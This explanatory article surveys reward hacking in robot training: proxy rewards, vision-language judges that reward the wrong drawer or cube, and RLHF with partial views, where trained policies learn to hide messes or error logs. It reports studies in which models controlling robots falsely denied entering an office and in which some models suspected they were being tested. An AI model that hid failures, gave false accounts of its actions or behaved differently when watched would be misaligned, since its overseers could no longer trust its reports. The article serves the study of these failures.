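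They also prove a lower bound on how much the true reward improves over the base policy. The bound is positive when the proxy has risen by more than √(1 − r²) × √χ² standard deviations. With a correlation of 0.8, a rise of 0.06 standard deviations is enough to guarantee a real improvement for the policy that hides toys on 2% of days. The policy that hides them half the time requires a rise of nearly 3.

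Chatbot developers already use a related penalty, which compares the probabilities of individual actions. Laidlaw and colleagues instead compare the situations the policy reaches, because small changes in action can add up. In a simulation of diabetes care, a policy that gave slightly less insulin each time looked close to the base policy action by action, but it let patients' glucose drift far outside the healthy range. The researchers tested both kinds of penalty in five environments. One was a small grid world where a robot waters tomatoes and can earn extra proxy reward by standing in a sprinkler, where all the tomatoes appear watered. The table gives the true reward in each environment (higher is better).

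| Environment | Base policy | Proxy, no penalty | Proxy, penalty on actions | Proxy, penalty on situations and actions | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.29 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.29 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −74.8 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | same as for actions | not tested |
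| Tomato watering | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.24 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Training without a penalty did worse than the base policy in every environment. The penalty on situations beat the base policy in all four environments where it differs from the penalty on actions, and in glucose control and tomato watering it came close to or exceeded training on the true reward. In the pandemic simulation, where the proxy left out the political downsides of decisions, it improved on the base policy only slightly and fell far short of what was achievable. The method's basic limitation is that it keeps a robot similar to its predecessor even when a very different one would be better.

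The figures also somewhat overstate how well each penalty would work in practice, because they show it at the strength that scored best on the true reward. A manufacturer would have to choose the strength without knowing the true reward.

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, try to do better by training the robot to perform as well as possible under the least favourable of all possible true rewards that have correlation r with the proxy under the trusted policy. Their formula is similar but has a smaller penalty term, and their lower bound on improvement is never below the earlier one. However, both bounds become positive at exactly the same point, so the new bound doesn't certify any additional policies as improvements.

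The earlier method relies on a second neural network to estimate how unusual each situation is. The more immediately useful finding is that this network had received too little training, so the robot could enter situations that the trusted policy never reached without receiving the full penalty. More thorough training greatly reduced this problem, even with the older formula. Liu and colleagues' own method gave better worst-case results than the older one and stayed competitive on true reward.

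They have no principled way to choose r, so they tried several values and kept the one with the best worst-case result for each task. The chosen values ranged from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for glucose. They also tested a version that assumes the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as speed and the distance between cars. This version shows which features a policy is neglecting, but it performed worse when the true reward included features missing from the list, which is the problem of omitted goods again.

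All methods of this kind face further difficulties in homes. If the trusted policy was learned by imitating people who dump everything into one basket, staying close to it preserves that habit. The mathematical guarantees also apply only to policies that stay within situations the trusted policy has already been in. When the owner starts the household's first jigsaw puzzle, those guarantees may not apply, even before the robot moves.

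## Task completion judged from camera images

Learning a chore by trial and error can take a robot thousands of attempts, far more than any owner will rate. Robotics researchers therefore increasingly use a vision-language model to score the attempts.

### How a video becomes a reward

The robot attempts the task in front of a camera, and software selects several frames, often eight, spread over the recording. A vision-language model receives these frames together with an instruction such as "put the toys in the basket". It returns a score, which becomes the reward for that attempt, and training adjusts the policy to increase the reward.

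*Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveys the forms the score can take. TOPReward, one of the simplest methods, prompts a general-purpose model to judge whether the video shows the task completed and uses the probability of the answer "true" as the score. *RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) presents a model of the same name that scores the whole attempt from 1 to 5, where 1 means that nothing relevant to the goal changed, 3 means good progress that still breaks a major requirement, and 5 means that the final state meets every requirement. Robometer, described in *ROBOMETER* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026), outputs a progress value between 0 and 1 and the probability that the task is done at each frame.

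Robometer learns to judge progress mainly from recordings of successful work. If a recording has eight frames, the fourth is labeled half done and the eighth finished, whatever the robot was doing at the time. These labels take no effort to produce, but they measure how much of a successful attempt has elapsed, which only roughly indicates the state of the room.

Lee and colleagues explain that before these models existed, researchers either had people label every attempt or wrote a scoring rule for each task and tuned it by trial and error. Labelling 5,000 attempts by hand, at thirty seconds each, would take about 42 hours. Hand-written rules are fast but brittle. Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026), in *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, mention rules that detect whether an object is in place by tracking coloured pixels in part of the image. In a living room, such a rule might fail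 as soon as somebody bought a red cushion. A vision-language model needs only a sentence describing the chore, so a manufacturer can start training on a new one the same day.

### How accurate the judges are

In January 2026, Lee and colleagues tested 22 vision-language models on 2,831 recordings of real robots whose labels people had checked. Each model predicted each recording's score from 1 to 5. The best was their own RoboReward 8B, which was off by 0.665 points on average, and the worst was off by 1.607. OpenAI's GPT-5 mini came second at 0.691. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, which Google had trained specifically for robotics, came eleventh at 0.906.

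To test whether a reward model's accuracy affects learning, the researchers trained simulated robots on three tasks using models of varying accuracy. More accurate models produced more successful policies, with a correlation of 0.83. The researchers then trained a real robot arm on two tasks, with rewards from a person or from one of two models. The table gives success rates over 20 trials.

| Source of the reward | Moving a toy monkey onto a towel | Opening a drawer |
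|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 5% | 10% |
| A person | 75% | 90% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |

RoboReward came close to the person's result on the drawer task, with a gap of two trials out of 20, but fell well short on the monkey task. The more accurate of the two models also trained the better robot, as expected from the simulations.

Still, the correlation of 0.83 is weaker evidence than it looks. Most of the judges behind it were versions of one model at different stages of training, so the correlation mainly shows that a well-trained judge does better than a poorly trained one. It can't show which of two good judges makes the more dangerous mistakes. The average error has a similar weakness, because a score two points too high counts the same as one two points too low.

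General-purpose models have improved since then. By November 2026, GPT-6 Astra had the best results on this benchmark and two others, using a prompting method that Memmel, Yin and colleagues (2026) introduce in *D&A*.

### Why passing a failure is worse than missing a success

Suppose a robot learning to tidy up toys succeeds in 5 of its first 100 attempts. A strict judge misses two of the successes and passes no failures, so training reinforces three good attempts. A lenient judge recognises all five successes but also passes two failures in which the robot pushed the toys under the sofa. Both judges are right 98 times out of 100. The strict judge's mistakes only slow learning down, but the lenient judge's mistakes reward pushing toys under the sofa, which is easier than tidying them properly. As the robot does this more often, the lenient judge makes more mistakes, so its 98% accuracy applies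 only to the robot's behaviour before training.

Random mistakes by the judge do less harm than false positives that the robot can bring about repeatedly. If a judge passes one failure in fifty at random, real successes still earn far more reward on average than anything else the robot could do.

Gumbsch and colleagues produced this effect with a simulated arm that had to assemble a nut. A general-purpose vision-language model supplied the only reward, and it often signaled success too early, for example when the arm had only picked up the nut. During training, the predicted reward rose while true success stayed at zero.

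Models that judge task completion tend to score attempts too generously, partly because their training data contains few failures. Laboratories mostly publish recordings of successful attempts. Lee and colleagues added failures by pairing videos of successes with instructions that the robot had not carried out. For instance, a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot became a failed attempt at "clean the pot on the stove". They also cut videos short to create half-finished attempts. When they trained the smaller RoboReward model without these additions, its average error rose from 0.845 to 1.450.

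General-purpose models also tend to treat the instruction as a description of what happened. Memmel and colleagues gave GPT-5.3 a video of a robot folding a shirt and asked it to reward the robot for unfolding one. The model did not point out the mismatch and wrote a short program that measured how much the picture changed between frames, which rewards any movement.

### Repairing the instruction with a few demonstrations

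Gumbsch and colleagues propose a fix, Demo2Reward, that rewrites the judge model's instruction without changing the model itself. A person first records three to ten demonstrations and marks the point at which the task is complete. Software cuts each recording into clips that all start at the beginning, with each clip ending one step later than the one before, so the early clips show unfinished work and the last ones show success. The judge scores these clips. A second model receives the instruction and some of the clips that the judge got wrong, and proposes a new wording. The software keeps the new wording if it scores better, and repeats the process 100 times.

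The score for a wording is

share of unfinished clips rejected + 0.01 × share of successes recognised,

so avoiding false positives counts for a hundred times as much as avoiding misses. A wording that made the judge reject everything would score 1 out of a possible 1.01, and a search that finds such a wording rarely gets away from it. The researchers therefore ran several searches and kept the best result.

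In a simulated task of putting a can in its place, the judge with the original instruction recognised every success but also passed 26.1% of the unfinished clips. With the new instruction it passed none of them, but recognised only 68.8% of the successes. These figures are inflated because they come from the same demonstrations that the search used. Robots also learned more with the new instruction, which is a better test. On a real arm that had to put a lid on a pot, a policy trained with the new instruction performed about as well as one trained with a manually defined success criterion. After about 100 attempts, its success rate was 20% higher than that of a policy trained with the original instruction.

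Some winning instructions were strange. One described a blue stick as red, apparently because the gripper made it look red to the model. Gumbsch and colleagues warn that an instruction fitted so closely to one camera may stop working when the view changes.

A model's verdict can also depend on how the instruction is worded. In *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)*, Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2026) collected 2,390 recordings of real robots and 21,673 paraphrases of their instructions, and checked that the paraphrases kept the meaning. The paraphrases changed single words, changed the grammar, or restated the action or goal. Rewording alone could change the verdict on the same video from failure to success. Larger models and explicit reasoning did not reliably help, but models trained to judge robots were much more stable. In a household, "tidy the living room" and "clear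 up in here" could therefore produce different rewards for identical work.

Another gap in Demo2Reward is that its clips all come from demonstrations of the right task. They can teach the judge to wait until the job is finished, but none shows a robot finishing the job on the wrong object.

### The right action on the wrong object

Liang and colleagues found this error in RoboReward, which often gave its highest score to a robot that had picked up the wrong object. To prevent the error in their own model, Robometer, they had trained it on videos paired with the wrong instruction and labeled as zero progress. They tested both models by training a real arm to put a bowl on a table, starting from a success rate of 20%. The rate rose to 55% with RoboReward scoring the attempts and to 85% with Robometer.

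Robometer had the same flaw. In *CRITICHACK*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. An attempt succeeded if the middle drawer ended at least 54 millimetres open. A failed attempt counted as a wrong-drawer failure if the robot pulled the upper drawer, which was already partly open, more than 20 millimetres further. The simulator tracked both drawers exactly, so the researchers could measure the outcome without relying on the judge.

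Each training run consisted of 5,040 attempts. Some runs used Robometer's success probability as the reward, some used RoboReward, and some used the simulator's own record of whether the task was complete. Before training, the robot succeeded in 17.2% of attempts and opened the wrong drawer in 14.1%. The table gives the changes in percentage points.

| Reward used in training | Success | Wrong-drawer failures |
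|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward 8B | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Simulator's record (ground truth) | +13.9 | +1.6 |

With Robometer as the judge, the robot's success rate rose from about 17% to 27% during training, but the share of attempts in which it opened the wrong drawer also rose, from one in seven to one in four. A developer who watched only the success rate would have concluded that training was working. Wrong-drawer openings did not increase this way when the same robot was trained on the same task with the same method but judged by the simulator's record, so the judge caused the increase.

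Luo and colleagues then ran the trained policies on a physical arm, with 120 trials for each condition. Wrong-drawer failures rose from 8.3% before training to 24.2% after training with Robometer and 10.0% after training on the simulator's record. Success rose from 10.8% to 17.5% with Robometer and 20.0% with the simulator's record. With so few trials, the size of the effect is uncertain, and the 95% interval for the gap in wrong-drawer failures runs from about 4 to 25 points.

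In a second set of runs, from a different starting policy, the researchers compared what the robot did in the same starting situations before and after training with Robometer. In 302 cases a failure of some other kind became a success, and in 189 it became a wrong-drawer failure. Only 45 successes became wrong-drawer failures, and 50 wrong-drawer failures became successes. The extra wrong-drawer failures arose because training mostly turned other kinds of failure into attempts that opened a drawer, often the wrong one.

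### Why the accuracy test passed

Developers often summarise a judge's accuracy as the chance that it scores a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure. A perfect judge gets 1, and random guessing gets 0.5. Robometer got 0.850 on the untrained robot's attempts, but only 0.539 when Luo and colleagues compared successes only with wrong-drawer failures.

The overall figure hides the weakness because it is a weighted average. The robot made 512 attempts and failed 424 of them. In 72 of the failures it opened the wrong drawer, while most of the other 352 made little progress. Robometer told successes from those other failures easily, with a figure of 0.914. Putting the two groups together gives

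(72/424) × 0.539 + (352/424) × 0.914 ≈ 0.850.

A clumsy robot makes its judge look good, because most of its failures are easy to recognise.

Robometer's error lies in matching words to objects. When the researchers changed the instruction to name the upper drawer, Robometer still gave higher scores to attempts that opened the middle one. Its score depended on whether the robot opened a drawer, and hardly at all on whether the instruction named that drawer.

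Robometer's developers recommend a training recipe that also uses the model to decide when an attempt is over. In a related experiment on the same task, this stopping test declared success in 89% of wrong-drawer failures but only 73% of real successes. Robots trained with the full recipe opened the wrong drawer about as often as those trained on Robometer's success probability alone.

### The reweighting formula

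When training penalises departures from a trusted policy, here the initial one, the objective is the average score minus β times a measure of how far the new policy has moved, called the KL divergence. A large β keeps the robot close to its old behaviour, and a small β lets the score dominate. The policy that does best on this objective follows a simple rule:

new frequency ∝ old frequency × exp(score/β).

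Every kind of attempt keeps some share of the total, but a higher score increases that share. The worked example in this table uses illustrative scores, starting frequencies close to those in the drawer experiment, and a β of 0.5.

| Outcome | Old frequency | Score | exp(score/0.5) | Frequency × exponential | New frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right drawer | 17% | 0.80 | 4.95 | 0.84 | 34% |
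| Wrong drawer | 14% | 0.75 | 4.48 | 0.63 | 25% |
| Other failure | 69% | 0.20 | 1.49 | 1.03 | 41% |

Dividing each product by their total, 2.50, gives the last column. The share of successes doubles, but the wrong drawer's share also rises, from 14% to 25%, although the judge scores it below success. Its share grows as long as it scores above the average attempt, which here is 0.38. In the experiment itself, Robometer's average score was 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-drawer failures and 0.32 over all attempts.

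Luo and colleagues give a general condition for this. Under gentle optimisation, an outcome becomes more common exactly when its average score exceeds the average score of the attempts it can replace. A robot can therefore learn to open the wrong drawer more often even when the judge scores successes highest.

Harder optimisation makes it matter more which outcome scores highest. Suppose the wrong drawer scored 0.85 in the example, slightly above success. With β at 0.5, success would still rise to 32% and the wrong drawer to 29%. With β at 0.02, success would fall to 9% and the wrong drawer would account for almost all the rest. A developer who gradually relaxed the penalty would see success rise and then fall. Karwowski and colleagues found this pattern in about a fifth of their experiments.

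Luo and colleagues saw this kind of collapse in a simpler version of the drawer task, where training could only choose among 24 fixed random inputs to the policy. With one training algorithm, the robot settled on the highest-scoring inputs, wrong-drawer failures came to dominate, and the success rate fell in both runs.

The formula only covers changes in how often a robot does things it already did. Full training can also create new behaviour, so the predictions are approximate. For example, if a robot has never pushed toys under the sofa, the formula keeps the frequency of that behaviour at zero, but the robot might learn it in real training.

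### Predicting the failure before training

All the quantities in the formula come from the untrained robot, so a developer can work out before training what a judge will amplify. Luo and colleagues tried this on a second task, in which the robot had to stack a bright red cube on a wooden block with a decoy cube nearby. The untrained robot chose a cube by its position, and colour had little effect on the choice. Stacking the decoy was therefore an alternative to stacking the target, so the researchers compared the scores of those two outcomes directly.

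Robometer tended to give higher scores to stacks made with the cube from the second of the two positions, whichever cube that was. The researchers predicted that training would increase wrong-cube stacks if a near-red decoy was in that position, but not if the cubes swapped places. They also predicted no increase if the target stayed in the first position but the robot trained with both a blue decoy and a near-red one. Robometer distinguished the blue cube from the target more reliably than the near-red one, enough for the combined scores to favour the target.

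All three predictions held, and swapping two cubes on the table changed whether the judge helped or harmed the robot's performance. In the arrangement flagged in advance, wrong-cube stacks rose from 20% to 69%. In the other two, they fell from 18% to zero, and the robot stacked the correct cube in more than 80% of attempts.

The same comparison works as a routine check. A developer records the untrained robot, labels each attempt as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure, and compares the judge's average scores for each group. This takes between 120 and 512 attempts, compared with 5,040 for a training run, and a person can label that many from video. The check was correct in all nine studies where Luo and colleagues used it. In seven of them they made the prediction before training, which is much stronger evidence than an explanation found afterwards, although nine studies of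 two tasks is still a small sample.

If the check fails, a tighter penalty on distance from the initial policy does not solve the problem. Wrong-drawer failures grew steadily with that distance, so the tighter penalty only slowed their growth. Subtracting the judge's score for "open the upper drawer" from its score for the correct instruction did not work either, because the difference still ranked wrong-drawer failures above successes.

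### Putting the other objects back

The successful repair removes any reward the robot got for moving objects the instruction did not mention. After each simulated attempt, the software copies the final scene and returns every unmentioned object to its starting position. It then renders the video frames again and gives them to the same judge. If the robot opened only the unmentioned upper drawer, the new frames show that drawer closed again, with no change for the judge to reward.

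With this change, the average score for a wrong-drawer failure fell from 0.61 to 0.19, below the average for all attempts. Robots trained on the re-rendered reward succeeded 14.1 points more often and opened the wrong drawer only 1.9 points more often, almost the same as with the simulator's own record. On the physical arm, the wrong-drawer failure rate was 10.8%, compared with 24.2% for the original Robometer reward. In the stacking task, such failures disappeared and success rose from 19% to 82%.

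Luo and colleagues also rendered the final scene again without moving anything back. The wrong-object failures returned, so the improvement had come from resetting the objects. They also tried a cruder rule that gave no reward if an unmentioned object had moved. It failed on the drawer task because successful attempts often nudged the other drawers slightly and so received no reward.

This repair would be harder to apply to a living room, because "tidy the living room" doesn't name the objects that should move, as "open the middle drawer" does. If the software took the instruction literally, it would put all fourteen toys back on the floor before the judge assessed whether the room was tidy. Someone would have to expand the instruction into a list of objects that the robot may move.

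Even with such a list, the method only removes the reward for disturbing objects that aren't on it, and doesn't add a penalty. Suppose the list contains only the toys and the robot breaks up the jigsaw while collecting them. The software restores the jigsaw in the frames before the judge receives them, so the robot gets a full score and has no reason to be careful with the jigsaw.

The repair also depends on training in simulation, where software can put a drawer back without anyone touching it. For real cameras, Memmel and colleagues use separate model calls to describe what the robot did and to judge it. An earlier step lists the objects in the scene, relevant and irrelevant, so that the description names them consistently. The model then describes what the robot did without access to the instruction, so the description can't simply echo it. In a further call, the model receives the instruction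 and the description, writes down what success would look like, and scores each moment against that.

A test of the new judge on a real robot arm used the instruction "put the fruit in the bowl". Before training, the policy kept grasping an ice cream cone and succeeded 10% of the time. The new judge gave those attempts a score of zero and rewarded handling the banana, and after about 90 minutes of training the policy succeeded 100% of the time. When trained with TOPReward, which gave high scores to both the cone and the banana, the policy ended with a 5% success rate.

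This is a good result on the kind of error Robometer made, though it comes from one task. The method also loses whatever the description leaves out. For example, "The robot moved the tray" could accurately describe an attempt that left the jigsaw intact or one that ruined it. Memmel and colleagues acknowledge that precise positions and distances are hard to put into words, and that the model sometimes describes things that did not happen.

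### From a tabletop to a living room

Most of these experiments involve a robot arm, a fixed camera and a task with a few objects. They show that a visual judge can reward the wrong outcome even when its accuracy and the robot's success rate both look good. The reweighting formula is not specific to drawers. When Figure tested its robots in unfamiliar homes, they failed 60% of living-room trials. If many such failures leave the room looking much as it did before, any shortcut that makes it look tidier will score above average and become more common.

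A manufacturer can't learn from the experiments how often this will happen in a home, or which shortcuts the robot will find. The researchers could count wrong-drawer failures because a drawer's position can be measured in millimetres, but the true value of a tidied room has no such measure. Zhang and colleagues also warn that the tests in this field measure different things, and that a reward can improve a policy without measuring progress accurately. A good benchmark result on short tasks with definite endings is therefore limited evidence about an afternoon of tidying.

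Results are less encouraging when tests consider how a robot does a task as well as what it achieves. Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *Position*, compared three robot judges with people who had ranked attempts at the same task. When the task was picking things up and putting them down, the judges agreed with people about which of two attempts was better 72% to 77% of the time. For tool use, such as wiping a whiteboard, they agreed 52% to 62% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. In one video, a robot was told to lift a lid and put it down without hitting a bowl. The lid hit the bowl, but all three judges kept raising the reward.

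Hitting a bowl is a side effect, and a living room has far more opportunities for side effects than a laboratory table. Tian and colleagues found that giving one of the judges written descriptions of typical failures barely helped. Showing it videos of real failures, with a score for each moment, improved its accuracy by about 10% even on the hardest tasks. Manufacturers with robots in homes will accumulate such videos, and Tian and colleagues urge manufacturers to keep and publish them.

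Longer tasks are also harder to judge. Eight frames cover a drawer task fairly well, but eight frames from 35 minutes of tidying are five minutes apart. A robot could put the letters in a kitchen drawer between two of them, and the final frame would show a clear coffee table whether or not the robot had filed the letters correctly. Liang and colleagues list long tasks and tasks that the camera can only partly see as limitations of Robometer. More frames would help with the letters if the camera followed the robot into the kitchen, but not with toys behind the sofa, which a human judge watching from the same angle would also miss.

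A manufacturer could still run Luo and colleagues' check in real homes, since it needs only a few hundred recordings and people to label them. But someone has to decide first which failures to label. In the laboratory, the other drawer and the decoy cube were obvious candidates. In a stranger's living room, the labeller would have to know that the papers on the coffee table matter and that the cardboard on the tray is a half-finished jigsaw.

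## Satisfaction judged from what the owner can see

In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues trained simulated robots on people's judgements instead of a hand-written score. People compared pairs of video clips and picked the better one, a reward model learned to predict their choices, and the robots trained on its predictions. According to DeepMind's 2020 post on specification gaming, a robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object instead learned to hover between the camera and the object, which fooled the people judging it. A single camera view gives little information about depth, so a hand in front of an object can look much like a hand around it.

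Researchers call this method reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and companies now use it to train chatbots. It is appealing because people often find it easier to recognise a good result than to specify one in advance. But they can judge only what they can see. An owner who looks round the living room sees the floor and the coffee table, but not the space under the sofa or the inside of the kitchen drawers. Automated judges that work from camera images have similar blind spots. Human raters also make assumptions about what they can't see, and training can produce behaviour that exploits those assumptions too.

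### Rating what probably happened

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, built a mathematical model of feedback from people who see only part of what a system did. Let s be everything that happens in the living room during the day, and o the view from the doorway at six. The owner knows o but not s, and so forms a belief B(s | o), which gives the probability of each course of events behind that view. The owner then judges the day by its expected value, the average of the true return G(s) over those possibilities, weighted by how likely the owner thinks each one is:

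G_obs(o) = Σ B(s | o) × G(s).

In this model, an owner comparing two days usually prefers the one with the higher expected value, and does so more reliably as the gap grows. Standard RLHF software treats these choices as if the owner had seen everything. With unlimited comparisons it therefore learns G_obs instead of G, and training finds the policy whose days look best on average. Collecting more ratings of the same kind does not help, because the ratings already reflect the owner's beliefs accurately and the error is in those beliefs.

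Suppose that toys put away in their basket are worth 10 to the owner, toys under the sofa are worth −2, and toys left in view are worth 0. A robot that tidies honestly succeeds half the time and otherwise leaves the toys in view, while a robot that pushes them under the sofa always clears the floor. From the doorway, the owner can't tell one clear floor from another, but thinks that a clear floor means proper tidying with probability 0.8. The owner therefore rates a clear floor at

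0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−2) = 7.6.

Hiding the toys gets a rating of 7.6 every evening, although it is worth −2 to the owner. Honest tidying is worth 5, but it gets 7.6 on half the evenings and 0 on the rest, an average of 3.8. Training on these ratings therefore produces a robot that hides toys.

The result hardly depends on the figure of 0.8. If the owner believes with probability p that a clear floor was honestly tidied, the owner's rating is 10p − 2(1 − p), or 12p − 2. Hiding earns this rating every evening and honest tidying earns it half the time, so hiding earns more whenever the rating is positive, which requires p > 1/6. The incentive to hide disappears only if the owner believes that at least five in six clear floors result from hiding.

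That threshold does not depend on the robot's success rate. An honest robot that succeeded on 95% of evenings would average a rating of 7.2, still below the 7.6 for hiding, although the owner would now lose far more if the robot switched to hiding. Greater skill narrows the difference in ratings but eliminates it only if the robot never fails.

An owner's trust may be reasonable when training starts. As long as the robot really tidies, every clear floor is a success, and a probability of 0.8 is if anything too low. It becomes too high only after training has shifted the robot towards hiding the mess. Lang and colleagues show that the problem would not arise for an owner who knew the robot's exact policy and reasoned perfectly about it, because that owner would give ratings that were right on average even without looking at the room. They call this case unrealistic, and it is even less realistic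 when the policy changes with every software update.

### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

Lang and colleagues use two errors to describe how such a policy can go wrong. A day's overestimation error is the amount by which the owner's estimate exceeds the true value, or zero if it does not, and its underestimation error is the amount by which the estimate falls short. Averaging each error over all the days a policy produces gives two numbers to compare with those of a reference policy.

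A policy shows deceptive inflation if it has a higher average overestimation error than the reference policy and also looks better to the owner. Hiding toys is an example because the owner rates the room at 7.6 when it is worth −2, an overestimate of 9.6, whereas the owner never overestimates honest tidying. Lang and colleagues borrow a definition of deception from philosophy that requires only that a system regularly cause false beliefs while pursuing something other than the truth. A robot that has learned to sweep toys under a sofa meets this definition even if it did not plan to deceive.

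Overjustification occurs when a policy has a lower average underestimation error than the reference policy but is worth less to the owner. The robot gives up some real value to make sure the owner notices its work. Lang and colleagues compare it to a doctoral student who spends all of a weekly one-hour meeting with an adviser going through last week's work, leaving no time to discuss what to do next.

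In the living room, the robot could put the toys in their basket and leave it open in the middle of the rug, where the owner can see every toy. Somebody then has to move the basket, so suppose this outcome is worth 8 instead of 10. The robot still succeeds only half the time, so the policy is worth 4 on average. The table compares this policy with the alternatives for owners who trust a clear floor to different degrees.

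| What the robot does | True value | Rating, trust 0.8 | Rating, trust 0.4 | Rating, trust 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puts the toys away | 5 | 3.8 | 1.4 | −0.4 |
| Puts them away but leaves the basket on the rug | 4 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Hides them under the sofa | −2 | 7.6 | 2.8 | −0.8 |
| Leaves them on the floor | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A trusting owner trains the robot to hide toys, and a wary owner trains it to display its work. Neither gets a robot that simply puts the toys away, although that is worth the most to both. If the robot couldn't use the basket trick, an owner with a trust of 0.1 would do even worse. That owner rates a clear floor below a messy one, so the best-rated policy would be to leave the toys where they are.

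The paper's main theorem applies when the same events always produce the same view. If training on such ratings leads to a policy that has the best ratings but not the highest true value, that policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, relative to a policy that has the highest true value but not the best ratings.

For any policy, the average rating minus the true value equals the average overestimation minus the average underestimation. Switching from the truly best policy to the best-rated one raises the rating and lowers the true value. This difference therefore grows, so overestimation must have gone up, underestimation must have gone down, or both. An increase in overestimation with a higher rating is called deceptive inflation, and a decrease in underestimation with a lower true value is called overjustification.

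The formal definitions cover somewhat more than their names suggest. Hiding toys meets both definitions when trust is 0.8. The owner underrated the honest robot's successes, at 7.6 instead of 10. A robot that only hides toys has no successes to underrate, so underestimation falls even though the owner has learned nothing. The basket on the rug, by contrast, is overjustification in the ordinary sense.

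Lang and colleagues illustrate both failures with a software assistant that installs programs while a person reads the log. In one example, the assistant can hide error messages, and training favours hiding them if the person is not suspicious enough when the log fails to mention a program. In the other, a successful installation leaves no message unless the assistant switches on a long, tedious report. A person who doubts that silent installations succeeded trains the assistant to produce the report. In experiments with simulated raters, the assistant switched from hiding errors to honest logging at exactly the predicted level of suspicion. The prediction for the long report was right in all but four of the settings tested.

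The same incentives apply to events the robot did not cause. In another of their examples, a policy learns to hide bad luck and to accept a loss for the chance to reveal good luck. If the cat knocks the jigsaw off its tray at noon, a robot trained on the evening rating has a reason to push the pieces under the rug, although leaving them in view would let the owner find them all.

The theorem covers methods that train directly on people's choices without a separate reward model. But it describes the end result of training on unlimited comparisons, so it doesn't show how quickly a robot would learn to hide toys or how much harm it would do in the process. It also doesn't show how often the best-rated policy differs from the best one. The two might be the same for a robot that washes windows in full view of its owner.

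### When the robot can answer questions

Lang and colleagues model an owner whose view depends only on the state of the room. They leave out systems that tell people about their own work, and give the example of an AI system that manages someone's savings and falsely assures them that the balance is rising. A household robot with a language model can also describe its own work. If the statement "the toys are all in the basket" raises an owner's confidence that the floor is clear from 0.4 to 0.8, the rating rises from 2.8 to 7.6, whether or not the statement is true.

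Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026), in *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, tested how general-purpose language models behave when they control a robot. The study came out of a fellowship programme at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. It tested each of the five latest generally available Claude models on two versions of six everyday scenarios. In one version, the model read a description of a hypothetical situation and responded in text. In the other, it controlled a simulated robot in the same situation and had to work out for itself what was happening.

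The models were nearly always helpful, honest and harmless in text, but did much worse when controlling the robot. Claude Fable 5.1 denied having entered a private office in 62 of 100 runs, although it knew or suspected that it had. Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller model, brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs. With 100 runs, chance could shift either figure up or down by nine or ten points, which is much less than the difference between the robot and text results.

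The office denials are false reports. The robot's surroundings had not misled the model, or at least not completely, and what it told the person did not match its own view of what had happened. The figure of 62 combines runs in which the model knew with runs in which it only suspected. A flat denial from a model that only suspects is overconfident, which is less serious than a lie, but a person who relies on it is equally misled.

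The knife accident looks like a failure of perception. The models seldom made harmful choices when the situation was described in text, and Bhamidipaty and colleagues attribute the gap between text and robot to models that often fail to understand their environment. A model that does not recognise the person on camera as a toddler cannot use the information it has about toddlers and knives. Better perception might prevent this accident, but it would do little in the office case, where the model had already partly recognised the truth.

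Neither result shows that training on satisfaction was the cause. The study compared text with robot control. To isolate the effect of ratings, it would have needed versions of the same model that differed only in whether they were trained on ratings. Fable 5.1 might deny entering an office because of habits it learned from text, or because it chose the more convenient answer when it was uncertain. The study does establish that a current model will sometimes give a false account of what its robot did. If owners reward reassuring answers, training on their ratings would make such accounts more common.

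Bhamidipaty and colleagues designed the scenarios to bring out failures, so the percentages are not estimates of what happens in homes. Simulation can also hide failures if a model behaves better when it suspects a test. *SayDo* (2026), a benchmark that compares the safety of models in chat and in robot control, searched models' written reasoning during hazardous tasks for such suspicions. They appeared in 19% of single-exchange episodes, but in only 6% of episodes where the model kept receiving new camera images as it acted. Most came from one model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which behaved unsafely in 24% of the episodes where it suspected a test and 39% of the others.

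*SayDo* found the same direction of difference in all three openly available models it examined, which suggests that tests in simulation may understate the danger. However, it did not find that suspicion systematically changed outcomes. In one episode, a model concluded that it was in a simulated test, considered that refusing might be the correct response, and carried out the hazardous pour anyway. The reasoning summaries of Claude Fable 5.2, a later version than the one that denied entering the office, contained no sign of such suspicions.

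### Looking under the sofa

The most direct remedy is for the owner to see more. Suppose the owner looks under the sofa on some evenings, chosen at random, and on those evenings rates the room at its true value. If q is the fraction of evenings with a check, the average ratings become

honest tidying: 3.8 × (1 − q) + 5 × q
hiding: 7.6 × (1 − q) − 2 × q.

Honest tidying scores higher on average than hiding the toys once q exceeds 0.35, so the owner must check more than one evening in three. That is a lot of checking, but the required rate falls quickly as the robot gets better at tidying. If honest tidying succeeds nine times in ten, checking about once every fifteen evenings is enough, because the robot gains less by hiding the toys and loses more when the owner finds them.

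This arithmetic holds only if the robot cannot tell when a check is coming and the owner looks in the right place. If the owner looks under the sofa only at weekends, training can produce a robot that hides toys there from Monday to Friday. If the owner checks only under the sofa, training discourages hiding toys there but not in the wardrobe.

Lang and colleagues point to research on how best to combine a few expensive judgements based on full information, such as thorough home inspections, with many cheap ones based on a partial view, such as evening star ratings. Raters could also watch the robot's recordings, which would show the toys going under the sofa. But an afternoon of footage takes a long time to watch, and many families would not want strangers to see it.

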